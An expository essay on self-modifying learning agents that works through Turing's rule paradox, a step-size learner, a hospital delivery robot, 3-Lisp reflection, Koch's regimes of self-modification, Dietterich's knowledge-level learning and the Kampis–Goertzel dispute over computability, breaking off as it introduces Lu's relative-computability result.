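# Self-modifying learning agents: revising representations and revising the processes that revise them

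## How can a machine with fixed rules change its own rules?

A learning agent is a program, or a robot controlled by one, that changes its behaviour in response to experience. In most learning agents, the designers fix the method of learning in advance. A spam filter may adjust thousands of numerical weights as its users mark messages as junk, but the procedure that adjusts the weights stays as the programmers wrote it. A self-modifying learning agent can change that procedure too. It may also change the features it uses to describe its input, the layout of its network or the text of its own program.

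The idea of a machine that changes its own rules is about as old as the electronic computer, and so is the doubt about whether it makes sense. The British mathematician Alan Turing stated this doubt as a paradox in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A machine's rules should completely describe how it will react, whatever its history and whatever changes it undergoes, which leaves nothing in the rules to change. Yet a machine that learns changes how it reacts, and it seems natural to call this a change in its rules.

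Turing conceded the first half of the argument, that rules in this full sense do not vary with time. He answered that learning changes other rules, "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". An example from the same paper shows both kinds. He imagined a machine that stores propositions, each with a status such as conjecture, proved theorem or well-established fact. Some of the propositions are commands, and the engineers build the machine to carry out a command as soon as it counts as well established. If a teacher tells the machine to do its homework, it records that the teacher said so, combines this with the stored proposition that everything the teacher says is true, and starts the homework. Other commands concern the machine's own reasoning, such as a command to drop a method once another has proved quicker. Turing expected the machine to produce some of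 these itself, by induction. Such a command changes how the machine reasons, and a later finding may displace it, but the built-in rule for carrying out well-established commands stays the same.

He also invited a comparison with the Constitution of the United States but did not explain it. He most likely meant that Congress makes and repeals statutes under a document that lays down how to do so. The comparison is imperfect because the Constitution can itself be amended, including the article that governs amendment, whereas a program cannot rewire the circuits that execute it unless the machine was built to allow it.

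### Stored programs and interpreters

The answer depends on how a digital computer stores its instructions. Turing introduced the computer by analogy with a clerk who calculates on paper and follows a book of rules. The machine has a store, an executive unit that carries out single operations such as addition, and a control that ensures instructions are carried out in the right order. The store replaces both the clerk's paper and the rule book. Program and data therefore sit in one memory, in the same format, an arrangement engineers call a stored program.

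Turing's sample instruction is the number 6809430217. The first four digits and the next four identify two positions in the store, and the final 17 is the code for adding the numbers in those positions and putting the result back in the second. Because the instruction is itself a number, the machine can do arithmetic on it. Adding 100 changes it to 6809430317, which refers to position 4303 instead of 4302, so the machine can change its program using ordinary addition.

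Before electronic computers existed, Turing (1936) described abstract machines that read and write symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules, and showed how to encode any such table as a string of letters. He then described a machine that stores another machine's encoded rules inside it and consults them at every step. If those rules can be replaced with others, the result is close to his universal machine, which imitates any machine whose description is on its tape. Programmers now call a program that reads and carries out another program an interpreter. The interpreter's own table stays the same whichever description it reads.

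The first programmers therefore expected to write programs that edited themselves, often for mundane purposes. In a 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer then under development in Britain, Turing discussed a routine for finding 1/a by repeated correction. Starting from a guess u, the routine repeatedly replaces u with u + u(1 − au) until the absolute value of 1 − au is less than 2⁻³¹. To leave the loop, the program can compute a quantity that is 1 when the result is close enough and 0 otherwise, and add it to the instruction that determines where the machine goes next. The altered instruction then sends the machine out of the loop, which makes this self-modifying code, though not what anyone would call learning.

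In the same lecture, Turing described a more ambitious machine, whose initial instruction tables could modify themselves for good reason. After a while, the instructions might have changed beyond recognition and still produce the results that users wanted, perhaps much more efficiently. He compared the machine to a pupil who had added much to his master's teaching by his own work. He said that the ability to alter instructions provides a mechanism for learning from experience, but does not get anyone very far. It leaves open which alterations to make.

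In a 1952 BBC radio discussion with Turing and two others, the mathematician Max Newman described a program for a chess problem in which White must force mate in two moves. The program picks a white move at random and works through all the consequences. If the move fails, the machine prints that it is wrong and stops. If the move succeeds, the machine prints it as the solution and replaces the instruction to choose at random with one that names the winning move. Every later run gives the right answer at once, even if the programmer never knew it. Newman thought that this could fairly be called learning. The learning is narrow, since the new instruction is of no use for any other problem, but the machine did change a line of its own program based on the result of its search.

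### One transition that never changes

The paradox dissolves completely once the description of the machine includes everything in it that can change. Call this the complete state: the data, the program, the position in the program, and any code that rewrites the program. For the tape machines of 1936, Turing's equivalent was the "complete configuration", which consists of all the symbols on the tape, the square under the reading head and the machine's internal condition. If s is the complete state at one moment and x is the input that arrives, a single function F gives the next complete state:

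s′ = F(s, x)

Turing illustrated this with a wheel that clicks through three positions and stops when someone pulls a lever. With three positions and two lever settings, a table of six entries fully describes how the wheel moves. The same kind of table describes a computer, but it would be too large to write out. Turing estimated that the Manchester machine of his day had about 2 to the power 165,000 states. The table can also include a random element, such as the throw of a die, if it counts as another input.

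The machine's complete state consists of a stored program p and the remaining data d. The interpreter, or equivalent control circuitry, takes p, d and the input x and produces a new program p′ and new data d′. In ordinary computing, p′ always equals p. In a self-modifying program, p′ sometimes differs from p, and from then on the machine treats the same data and input differently. The function F does not change. Turing's rules of "ephemeral validity" are p, and his time-invariant rules are F.

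Turing used the same reasoning in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948) to call talk of a machine modifying itself nonsensical, though convenient. He defined a machine as the relation between its successive configurations, and a machine defined that way cannot change over time. The talk is convenient because a machine started in a particular configuration may be unable to reach some others without outside interference. If we ignore those, the remaining configurations follow one another in a different pattern from the full set, so they look like a different machine. We can also divide a machine's operations into normal and self-modifying ones, and regard the machine as unaltered as long as only normal operations occur. Turing warned that this is of little interest unless we make the division with great care. He thought the natural case was a computer that alters the part of its store that holds its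 instructions.

If enough is included in the state, any change at all can be described as leaving F unchanged, which limits what the complete-state description can do. It guarantees that a self-modifying machine has a definite law of motion that someone can in principle study, but it is no help in deciding which of the machine's many possible changes deserve attention or whether they are any good. The guarantee covers only changes that come about through the machine's own operation and its inputs. Turing called it "paper interference" when inputs altered the machine's behaviour. If an engineer opens the case and replaces a part, which he called "screwdriver interference", F itself changes, unless the description includes the engineer too.

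### Terms for the parts

A *representation* is anything an agent stores and reads to describe the world, itself or its options, such as a map, a set of features, a hypothesis or a memory of past cases. A *process*, such as inference, search or planning, changes representations. The *update rule* is the process that uses new experience to change what the agent has stored. In the spam filter, the list of words it counts and the weight of each word are representations, and the procedure that shifts the weights after each mistake is the update rule.

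Ordinary learning changes what the agent has recorded, such as facts or parameter values, and leaves the update rule alone. *Self-modification* is a change that the agent makes to its own update rule, architecture, code or goals. The part of the agent that proposes such changes is the *improver*. Many designs also contain an *acceptance rule*, a test for whether to keep a proposed change. The *fixed core* is the part that the agent cannot revise, such as the hardware or an interpreter that the running program has no permission to edit.

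These distinctions are independent of one another. A spam filter that starts recording the hour each message arrives changes its representation more deeply than any adjustment to its weights could, but its update rule may stay the same.

### A learner that changes its step size

A very small learner is enough to show all of this in numbers. Its task is to estimate some quantity from a series of readings. It holds an estimate w, and when a reading x arrives it applies the update rule

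w := w + h(x − w)

The difference x − w is the error, and the step size h is the fraction of the error that the learner corrects. A second rule halves h before the update whenever the error has the opposite sign to the previous one, because an estimate that was too low and is now too high may have moved too far. In this example, w starts at 0, h starts at 0.5, and the readings are 10, 10 and 0.

| Reading | Error | h in use | New estimate | Estimate if h stays at 0.5 |
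|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0 | −7.5 | 0.25 | 5.625 | 3.75 |

At the third reading the error turns negative, the second rule cuts h to 0.25, and the estimate falls by 1.875 instead of 3.75. The update rule is now a different recipe for turning an old estimate and a reading into a new estimate. It took the plain average of the two when h was 0.5, but now gives three quarters of the weight to the old estimate. At the second reading, for example, the learner had an estimate of 5, received a 10 and moved to 7.5. With h at 0.25, it would have moved to 6.25.

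The complete state has three components: w, h and the last error, e. From any state (w, h, e) and any reading x, the next state follows in four steps:

1. Compute the new error, d = x − w.
2. If d and e have opposite signs, let h′ = h/2. Otherwise let h′ = h.
3. Let w′ = w + h′d.
4. The next state is (w′, h′, d).

If e starts at 0, so that the first error cannot count as a change of sign, the sequence is (0, 0.5, 0), (5, 0.5, 10), (7.5, 0.5, 5), (5.625, 0.25, −7.5). F consists of four steps, and those same steps produced every move in the sequence, including the last, which changed the update rule.

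In the terms above, w is a representation, the formula with its current h is the update rule, and the halving rule is the improver. There is no acceptance rule, so every halving stands. The halving rule belongs to the fixed core, along with the arithmetic, because nothing in the learner can alter it. No step raises h, so once h has dropped to 0.25, the learner can never return to a state with h at 0.5. The states it can still reach follow Turing's "different" pattern of succession. Ten changes of sign would bring h below 0.0005, after which the estimate would hardly move, however wrong it was.

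The example also does not show that the change was an improvement. If the true quantity is 10 and the last reading was an outlier, 5.625 is the better estimate, but if the quantity has dropped to 0, the learner would have done better to leave h unchanged. The readings so far are not enough to tell which is the case.

Whether this learner modified itself depends on how it is described. A programmer could store h as data alongside w, in which case the learner has only adjusted two numbers by a fixed procedure. Or the programmer could write 0.5 into the instruction itself and have the machine overwrite it with 0.25, which counts as self-modification by Turing's 1948 criterion. Both versions would produce the same estimates. One question, then, is where to draw the line between the part of an agent that is revised and the part that does the revising, and whether there is a better basis for drawing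 it than convenience. Another is what anyone can prove about an agent once that line may move. Some have claimed that self-modifying machines fall outside the theory of computation, while the Gödel machine design requires the agent to prove that a rewrite is worthwhile before making it.

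## How can what an agent revises be told apart from what does the revising?

Imagine a robot that carries medicines around a hospital. Five of its parts could change:

- A map stores the time, in seconds, that each corridor takes to cross.
- A map-update rule corrects the map after each trip. If the map gives time t for a corridor and the robot took time x, the rule replaces t with t + h(x − t).
- The learning rate h, which works like the step size in the earlier example, is a number in a settings file. It starts at 0.25.
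- A chooser runs every night. It replays the last hundred trips under this rule and under a rival rule, which discards the old time and keeps only the latest. It then puts in force whichever rule predicted the trips with the smaller average error.
- An interpreter reads the text of the rules and the chooser and carries it out. It is a file of machine code, and the robot has permission to overwrite it. The processor that runs the interpreter is hardware, which the robot cannot alter.

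Suppose the map gives 60 seconds for the east corridor and 75 for the west, so the robot goes east. One day a crowd delays it, and the trip takes 100 seconds. The rule raises the stored time to 70, and the robot keeps going east. With h at 0.5, the stored time would have risen to 80 and the robot would have switched to the west corridor. Editing the learning rate can therefore change the route, as editing the map can, but the effect comes later.

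The robot's update rule is stored as data, as programs are in Turing's stored-program machines, so calling the map a representation and the rule a process does not fully separate them. The interpreter reads the rule's text much as the route planner reads the map, and the robot can edit that text.

Stored data can also serve as a procedure. If the robot measures times in whole seconds from 0 to 299, engineers could replace the formula with a table of 300 × 300 = 90,000 entries that gives the new time for every pair of old and observed times. The robot would look up row 60 and column 100, find 70, and behave as before, apart from rounding. Its update rule would then be stored data that it reads, like the map. Changing a single entry from 70 to 75 would change both the table and how the robot learns. The distinction is even less clear in some neural networks that rewrite their own weights as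 they run, because the same numbers hold what the network has learned and determine how it will learn next.

Representation and process are therefore roles that a part plays relative to other parts. The update rule is a process relative to the map it changes and a representation relative to the interpreter that reads it. A firmer distinction needs another criterion, such as whether something must always run the part, whether the agent can reach it, how much depends on it, or what the agent knows after the change.

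### Why some process must always be running

If any one procedure can become data, perhaps all of them could at once, and an agent would consist only of representations, all open to revision. The classic argument against this comes from Lewis Carroll's 1895 comic dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, in which Achilles tries to make a tortoise accept the conclusion of a short proof from Euclid. Premise A is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Premise B is that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other.

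The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees once Achilles has written C in his notebook, but points out that someone might accept A, B and C and still not accept Z, unless he also granted D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles then has to add E for the same reason. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps with several million to come.

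A robot that only stored sentences could not act on them. Suppose its memory holds "The east corridor is closed" and "If a corridor is closed, take another one". The robot needs a procedure to combine the two. Engineers could add a third sentence saying that a robot holding the first two must avoid the east corridor, but the robot would still need a procedure to apply it. The table of 90,000 entries also does nothing without a procedure that finds the right row and column. A process can become a representation, but only if another process reads it.

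The philosopher William Wisdom questioned the starting point of the regress in 1974. Rapaport (2010) relays a colleague's summary of the point, which is that it may be unclear what it means to accept "A implies B" as a premise. One could argue that someone who claims to accept A, B and C but will not conclude Z has not really accepted C, in which case the regress never starts. This may resolve the problem for Achilles but not for the robot, because a machine can hold a premise simply by having the sentence in memory, where it can stay indefinitely without any procedure acting on it.

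A better reply is to accept the regress but question how much follows from it. Weatherson (2009), in *Rules, norms and basic knowledge*, agreed that we cannot treat every rule as a further premise, but noted that Carroll said little about which rules there must be. The single rule that leads from "if P then Q" and P to Q might be enough. Bayesians, who treat learning as the revision of probabilities in light of evidence, seem to think they need only one rule of inference, conditionalisation. Weatherson added that nothing in the argument excludes further rules. So the part of an agent that has to run without being read could be very small, and nearly everything that determines how the agent learns could be text it can revise.

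The regress also requires only that some process be running at every moment, which need not always be the same one. Suppose the robot has two interpreters, each with permission to overwrite the other. The first rewrites the second and hands over control, and the second then rewrites the first. Every line of both programs can be rewritten at some point, although one of the programs is always running. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, make a similar point about organisms and societies, which change the rules that govern them. They argue that the apparent paradoxes of self-reference disappear once the description includes time and the loop becomes a sequence of steps. The robot cannot change its processor, but that limit comes from how the engineers built the robot and is not required by Carroll's argument.

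### A program that can reach its own interpreter

Overwriting an interpreter is a crude way to change it, because the new version has no record of what the old one was in the middle of doing. In the early 1980s, Brian Cantwell Smith designed a programming language, 3-Lisp, in which a running program can inspect and alter its own interpretation. He called this procedural reflection.

The older language Lisp was a natural starting point because Lisp programs are lists, and lists are also the data they work on. Programmers had long written Lisp interpreters in Lisp. But if a program only contains a copy of such an interpreter, editing the copy doesn't change how the program runs. Smith wanted a causal connection between a program's description of itself and what the program does, so that changing either one would change the other.

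Suppose, for example, the robot's update rule reads the learning rate, h, from the settings file, and the robot also copies h into a status report for the engineers. If the robot changes h from 0.25 to 0.5 in the report, the report becomes wrong but the robot learns as before. If it makes the same change in the settings file, the next correction to the map is twice as large. The number in the settings file cannot be wrong in this way, because it is the one the rule uses.

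3-Lisp extends this connection to the interpreter. Wand and Friedman (1988), in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, explained that an interpreter written in 3-Lisp runs every 3-Lisp program. That interpreter is a 3-Lisp program too, so another interpreter runs it, and so on upwards without end. This is the tower of interpreters. A program can call a special kind of procedure, a reflective procedure, which runs one level up, as if it were part of the program's interpreter. There it receives as ordinary data what the interpreter was working with:

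- the expression that the interpreter was dealing with,
- the current values of the program's variables, and
- a record of what the program still has to do.

The reflective procedure can change any of these before the program resumes. If the robot's rules were written in 3-Lisp, such a procedure could detect that the timer had failed halfway through a map update, discard the rest of the update and let the delivery continue. Programmers can also use reflective procedures to write debuggers, or new kinds of loops and exits, without changing the language's implementation.

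No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, but 3-Lisp does not require one to. At any moment, a program has made only finitely many reflective calls. Above some level, every interpreter is therefore the standard one, doing nothing except running the standard interpreter below it. Those levels would use up time without affecting the result, so the implementation leaves them out. It works roughly as follows:

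1. An ordinary program outside the tower runs the user's program directly and does the job of the first interpreter.
2. When the user's program calls a reflective procedure, the implementation constructs the state that the next interpreter up would have had if it had been running all along, and continues at that level.
3. When the code at that level returns to routine interpretation, the implementation drops back down and keeps the upper level's state in case the program needs it again.

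The second step is practical because Smith's standard interpreter builds up no long history of its own while it runs another program. The implementation can therefore reconstruct the interpreter's state on demand.

A 3-Lisp program can thus reach any level of the tower, but it cannot reach the program that shifts between levels. That program and the hardware beneath it are the fixed core. Wand and Friedman described the tower without using reflection. This supports the view that a reflective program is an ordinary program with unusual access to itself and needs no new kind of machine.

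The test of causal connection distinguishes an agent that changes itself from one that changes only its records about itself. The test is too coarse to sort those changes further, because both editing the learning rate and completely rewriting the update rule pass it.

### How deep a change goes

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, ranked changes by their target. He divided the complete state of a system into an ordinary state x and an organisation O. The organisation has three components: the rules Φ by which the system functions, the mechanisms M that can change those rules, and the criteria N by which the system evaluates changes. With W for the environment, the whole develops as

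(x′, O′) = F(x, O, W), where O = (Φ, M, N).

The robot's position and battery charge belong to x. The corridor times belong to Φ, because Koch uses "rule" for any functional structure that constrains a class of operations, and the corridor times constrain the choice of route. The update rule and the chooser belong to M. The chooser compares its two candidates by their average error, which is N.

He distinguished four regimes according to the deepest part that changes:

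1. In the fixed regime, the system acts without changing its organisation. An example is a simple automaton that follows a table of transitions which it cannot alter.
2. In the local regime, only low-level rules change. Koch's example is a model of animal conditioning from 1972, in which the strength V of an association changes by αβ(λ − V) after each trial. The target λ and the fraction αβ correspond to x and h in the robot's rule, and the formula stays the same.
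3. In the structural regime, a control rule or a mechanism of change is itself the target. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each choice was right. When the examiner changes the correct rule without warning, the person has to give up one sorting rule for another.
4. In the last regime, the criterion changes. Someone who decides to have a child may expect parenthood to alter what they value, including the standards by which they will later judge the decision.

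Koch revised the paper after its first version of March 2026, and the revisions show how hard the regimes are to apply. One of his examples is a neural network that Jane Wang and colleagues trained in 2016 so that its internal activity would do the learning on each new task. The first version placed this network in the structural regime. The revised version places it there only if its procedure for adapting changes, and in the local regime if that procedure stays fixed. The first version also required a system in the structural regime to represent the rule it was changing. The revised version drops this requirement, so a system in that regime can change a rule it doesn't represent.

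The robot's chooser raises the same difficulty as Wang's network. When it replaces the averaging rule with its rival, the robot uses a different update rule, which looks like a structural change. But a programmer could describe the two rules and the chooser as one larger update rule with a stored switch, in which case the procedure for adapting stays the same every night and only the switch's position differs. Koch acknowledged in the first version that the boundaries are sharp in the formalism and may be blurred in practice. An observer also can't tell from behaviour alone which level changed. If the robot moves to the west corridor after one slow trip, it may have a higher learning rate, a different update rule or a new number in its map.

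Koch's argument for a fixed core is another regress, this time about evaluation. Suppose that over the last hundred trips, the averaging rule missed by 8 seconds on average and by 60 at worst, while the rival missed by 10 on average and by 25 at worst. The averaging rule wins on average error and the rival on worst error. If the robot switched standards during the comparison, there would be no definite winner until a further standard determined which standard applied. That further standard could be changing too, and would then need another to settle it. The regress stops only at a standard that stays fixed. In the first version, Koch concluded that a system in the structural regime has a fixed rule at the top of its hierarchy at every moment, though not necessarily the same rule at every moment. In the revised version, Koch makes the narrower claim that when a system judges a change in a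 determinate way, some criteria and conditions stay stable while it does so.

The argument supports only the narrower claim. A change that nothing evaluates does not need a stable standard, and the learner that halved its step size had no acceptance rule. It would also be consistent with the argument if the robot changed its standard from one night to the next.

Koch's core is also a different part of the agent from Carroll's, since Koch's argument requires something that evaluates and Carroll's regress requires something that executes. In the robot, the processor always executes, and the average-error score evaluates. The engineers could let the robot rewrite its score without giving it access to the processor, or they could fix the score permanently and send the robot a new processor every year. Saying that an agent must have a fixed core, without specifying which part is meant, leaves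 out most of what an engineer would need to know.

When the score itself is up for revision, judging the change by the robot's current score favours keeping that score. Switching from average error to worst error would bring in the rival rule, which raises the average error from 8 to 10 seconds but cuts the worst error from 60 to 25. The switch is therefore a mistake by the current score but an improvement by the new one. Koch calls this the "teleological lock". He suggests that people get past it without resolving it, because experience changes what they care about or because they commit themselves to something they know will change them. A program could also try out the new score on a copy of itself, but it would still have to judge the copy's performance by its present score.

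Besides depth, Koch's other axis distinguishes the rules in effect in a system, the rules it represents and the rules it can causally reach. The robot's learning rate can be all three at once. The interpreter is in effect and within reach, but if the robot has no description of it, it can only overwrite it blindly. The speed limit in the motor controller may be a number that the robot can read but not change. A rule can also be in effect without being represented or within reach. For example, if the averaging rule mixes busy mornings with quiet evenings, the robot will underestimate its morning trips every day, and none of its files will record the pattern.

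In the first version, Koch said that artificial systems have a clear view of their own operating rules but none of their ultimate criteria. He said the opposite of people, who can reflect on their values but don't know how they recognise a face. The revised version separates what a system can see of itself from what its designers can see, so an engineer's view of a robot's code no longer counts as the robot's view of itself. It also presents the contrast between people and machines as a conditional hypothesis. Koch proposed experiments that would give people or artificial agents a false account of their own strategy, correct it, and measure whether they then adapt faster, but he has not reported results.

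All of these classifications assume a boundary around the system. If the manufacturer sends the robot a new update rule, the system made up of the robot and the manufacturer's servers has modified itself, but the robot alone has not. Koch asks anyone who says a system modifies itself to state the boundary first. Drawing a wider boundary changes which system is being discussed but does not make the robot any better at changing itself.

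### What the agent knows afterwards

Thomas Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, ignored the parts of a system and asked what it knows before and after it learns. He built on the knowledge level, a way of describing computers that Allen Newell had introduced a few years earlier. At this level, an observer disregards how a system works and treats it as an ideally rational agent. The observer ascribes goals and knowledge to the system and predicts that it will choose actions it knows lead to its goals. Such an agent also knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. An ideal chess player who knows the rules therefore already knows every winning move, although no real computer could work them all out.

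On this description, it makes no difference whether an agent stores a fact or infers it when needed, so some learning programs gain no knowledge. LEX was a program that solved integrals by trying operations such as integration by parts. With practice, it learned heuristics about which operation suited which kind of expression. But with enough time and memory, LEX could have solved the same integrals at the outset, so practice only made it faster. Dietterich called this kind of improvement symbol-level learning.

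MRS, a database that drew logical conclusions, gained knowledge. When it contained only the facts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, it could not determine whether Homer was mortal. After a user typed in that Homer was a man, it could conclude that he was mortal.

Other programs go beyond their evidence. Dietterich described how AQ11, a program that derives general rules from examples, might learn what counts as pretty. Given a small red square and a big black circle that are pretty, and a small black circle that is not, it prints the rule that everything big or red is pretty. This rule does not follow from the three examples. An observer could make it follow by saying AQ11 already knew that either all big or red things are pretty, or all big or black things are. But researchers had also used AQ11 to derive rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 diseased plants.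 The observer would then have to say that AQ11 knew something about soybeans before it received any examples, which Dietterich thought absurd. He concluded that such programs make inductive leaps, which a knowledge-level description cannot predict.

Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* reduced the scheme to two properties: whether an observer can predict the system from its goals and knowledge, and whether that knowledge changes over time. LEX and MRS are both predictable, but LEX's knowledge stays the same while MRS's grows. AQ11's knowledge also grows, but not predictably.

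The robot can learn in all three ways by changing only its map. If it works out and stores the quickest route between every pair of wards, it only becomes faster. If the hospital's computer reports that the east corridor is closed and the robot marks this on the map, it gains a fact. If it raises its estimate for the corridor to 70 seconds after one slow trip, it makes a leap, since a single trip entails nothing about the next one. Dietterich's distinction therefore does not coincide with the one between representations and processes. Storing the routes changes a representation but only affects how the robot computes, whereas replacing the update rule changes a process and affects what the robot comes to believe.

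The learning rate fits this scheme badly. When h rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the robot learns nothing about the hospital, and its next route does not change. It does not become faster either, but after the next slow trip its estimate will differ from the one the old rate would have produced. An observer could say that the robot has acquired the belief that corridor times drift quickly, because statisticians derive step sizes from such assumptions. Dietterich rejected a similar interpretation in the soybean case, but it is more plausible here because it requires only one simple belief.

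Ignoring speed also leaves out a factor that can affect the robot's choices. If the robot has two seconds to choose a route and its search takes ten, a stored list of routes lets it make a good choice when it would otherwise have to guess. Dietterich called the knowledge level a "radical approximation" whose predictions real systems cannot always satisfy, but he valued it as an ideal to measure them against.

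### The same five edits under each criterion

The table below takes one edit to each part of the robot:

- Map: the robot changes the east corridor from 60 to 70 seconds.
- Map-update rule: it rewrites the text of the rule to ignore any trip that took more than three times as long as expected.
- Learning rate: it changes h from 0.25 to 0.5.
- Chooser: it rewrites the chooser to compare rules by their worst error instead of their average error.
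- Interpreter: it installs a version that saves the results of past calculations and reuses them.

| Part | What must still run (Carroll) | Does the edit act through a working self-description? (Smith) | Regime (Koch) | Effect on knowledge (Dietterich) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Route planner | No, the map describes the building | Local | New estimate, by an inductive leap |
| Map-update rule | Interpreter | Yes | Structural | None yet, but different leaps later |
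| Learning rate | Update rule | Yes | Structural | None yet, but different leaps later |
| Chooser | Interpreter | Yes | Change of criterion | None yet, but possibly different leaps later |
| Interpreter | Processor | No, the robot has no description of it | Structural and blind | None, only greater speed |

The criteria disagree most about the interpreter. Everything else in the robot's software depends on it, and for Koch a change to it is structural. But Dietterich's scheme puts this edit in the same class as LEX's heuristics, because the robot gives the same answers, only sooner. The scheme would classify an edit to the interpreter differently if it made the robot draw different conclusions from the same trips. For example, if the new interpreter rounded every result down to a multiple of ten, a 90-second trip would leave the stored estimate at 60 seconds instead of raising it to 67.5.

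The engineers could store the learning rate h in more than one way, as with the earlier learner's step size. In the settings file, changing h alters one number. In the table of 90,000 entries, it would alter 89,700 of them before rounding, all except the 300 in which the old and observed times agree. Koch classifies a part by what it does to other parts, so his verdict is the same in both cases. Smith's test depends on the format. If the engineers compiled the update rule into machine code with 0.25 built in, the robot's edits to the settings file would have no effect.

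Dietterich's and Koch's schemes also differ in how they treat an edit to the chooser. Koch puts a change from average to worst error in his deepest regime and a change from nightly to weekly comparison in the structural regime, although both edit one line of the same program. In Dietterich's scheme, neither edit adds a fact about the hospital, and the effect of each depends on which update rule the chooser then selects.

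A shallow edit can have larger effects than a deeper one. If the robot wrongly marks the only corridor to the pharmacy as closed, deliveries of medicine stop at once, whereas a change in h from 0.25 to 0.26 would hardly be noticeable in a year. Koch's ranking describes what an edit is aimed at, so an engineer has to work out separately how much harm it could do. Learning theorists, who want to prove how well an agent can still learn after a change, have used another division, into five parts.

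## Can a learner that rewrites itself be analysed formally?

In the 1991 book *Self-Modifying Systems in Biology and Cognitive Science*, the Hungarian systems theorist George Kampis argued that no algorithm can describe a system that truly modifies itself. Writing down a robot's complete state requires knowing in advance what kinds of thing the state can contain, such as corridor times and update rules. Kampis claimed that some systems keep producing new parts, and with them new variables, so nobody can list those kinds beforehand.

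Kampis explained in *Computability, Self-Reference, and Self-Amendment* (1995) that a program on an ordinary computer can rewrite itself only in part. Even one that could change its interpreter and operating system could not change the processor. He attributed this limit to the separation of software from hardware, and he looked for systems without that separation.

### Systems that make their own parts

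One of Kampis's models was Nomic, a game the philosopher Peter Suber devised. It starts with 29 rules, and a move is a proposal to change one of them. The players vote on each proposal under the rules then in force, and could eventually replace all the rules with those of Monopoly. Because the changes in Nomic come from players outside the rules, Kampis wanted a system whose rules carry themselves out and produce new rules without players. He called this a component-system, and his main example was a mixture of large molecules whose reactions create new molecules.

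The 1991 book gave three conditions for a component-system:

- It has a finite stock of permanent building blocks.
- An open-ended variety of components can be composed from the blocks.
- The system's own processes assemble and take apart the components, and every admissible component can actually arise.

Kampis found a mechanism for this in genetics. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so the letters ATGCATGCA give ATG, CAT, GCA from the first letter but TGC, ATG from the second. In the virus φX174, one stretch of DNA codes for more than one protein in this way, and other molecules in the infected cell determine which protein the cell makes. Kampis called the window through which a system reads its stored information a reading frame. A Turing machine has one frame, fixed by its design. In a component-system, each new molecule can change how the system reads the older ones, which leads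 to further molecules and frames.

He expected the objection that a larger Turing machine could include all the frames discovered so far. He answered that anyone can add another frame to a fixed set, so self-modifying systems have an unbounded set of frames, while algorithms have a bounded one. In the book, his "Main Theorem" is that a self-modifying system's behaviour is uncomputable and unpredictable, because nobody can know the names of its components, or what the names encode, before the system produces them.

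### An unlimited supply of parts from a fixed rule

"Uncomputable" does not follow from "unbounded", because a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases. The rules of long multiplication fit on a page and work for any pair of numbers. A universal machine has one finite table and can run an unlimited number of programs, each of which makes it treat the same data differently. Kampis therefore needs the stronger premise that no finite rule generates the frames. He asked his readers to agree that the context in which a component acts is never finitely definable, "because it just slips out of hand", but he did not prove it.

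In *Self-Generating Systems*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (1994) accepted Kampis's picture of systems that construct themselves, but not his claim that they are uncomputable. He argued from Kampis's own example, LEGO. Each possible LEGO structure can be assigned a unique binary string, and each string can be read as a program that turns strings into other strings. Structures can then act on other structures to produce new ones, and the whole LEGO universe can run on an ordinary computer. Goertzel thought this universe would fail only the third condition, because its fixed dynamics would reach some structures and miss others.

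Goertzel's remedy was to add random errors. If each operation occasionally goes wrong, every structure has some chance of appearing, however small. A computer that can make random choices can run such a system. His example was a robot that rebuilds its own body and brain but sometimes moves its arms slightly wrongly. After fifty years of accumulated errors, nobody could predict what it would have become. He also cited the physicist David Deutsch's result that a quantum computer can simulate any system that obeys quantum physics as accurately as one likes, yet computes no function that a Turing machine cannot. Goertzel acknowledged that a future theory of quantum gravity might involve uncomputable processes, but he saw no sign of this in the existing approaches.

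The self-generating systems of his title formalise the idea. At every step, each component acts on the others, and a further rule, which may include random errors, transforms the results into the next collection of components. In one of his small examples, the components f, g and h follow five rules:

- f turns itself into g, and turns g into f.
- g leaves itself unchanged, and turns f into h.
- h turns f into g.

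If the system starts with f and g, the first step produces g, f, g and h. The component h is new, but five fixed rules already covered it. The next step includes h, and from then on the collection stays at f, g and h.

The third condition may not require randomness. A program that built every LEGO structure with one brick, then every structure with two, and so on, would eventually reach any given structure. The condition rules out all programs only if no algorithm can list the admissible components, and Goertzel had to assume something of this kind to reconstruct Kampis's theorem. A system with randomness can also be described formally. If the errors are treated as inputs, like the throw of a die in a transition table, the robot follows a fixed law at every step and is unpredictable only because nobody knows the errors in advance.

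The dispute therefore depends on whether some finite rule determines which components are possible and what each does to the others. Such a rule exists for a software agent, because the processor's manual lists its instructions and their effects. Kampis himself made the same point about computers. For a robot that rebuilds its own hardware, the answer depends on physics, and known physics supports Goertzel's position.

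A weaker version of Kampis's argument survives. In a sympathetic review of the 1991 book in *Book Reviews and Abstracts*, Joslyn (1996) discussed a "universal library" that would list all possible components in advance, such as every possible genome. Kampis had replied that describing a component takes about as much information as making it, so a model saves no work and one has to let the system run. Joslyn agreed but thought Kampis should grant that such models exist in principle and argue that they are useless in practice. There are about 10⁶⁰ DNA sequences of only 100 letters, far too many to list. This argument concerns how much work prediction takes, and it leaves open the possibility of proving something about all the components without listing them.

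### One simulator for every revision

Lu (2026) proved a result of this general kind in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*. Lu defines the complete state to include the solver that answers questions, the surrounding control code, memory, stored data, the trainer, the evaluator that scores candidates, the improver and a history of the run. The agent may also consult a resource, A, which could be a database, a teacher or nothing. Its task is to answer a yes-or-no question about every whole number, such as whether the number is prime. The task is computable from A if some program that can consult A always finishes with the right answer.

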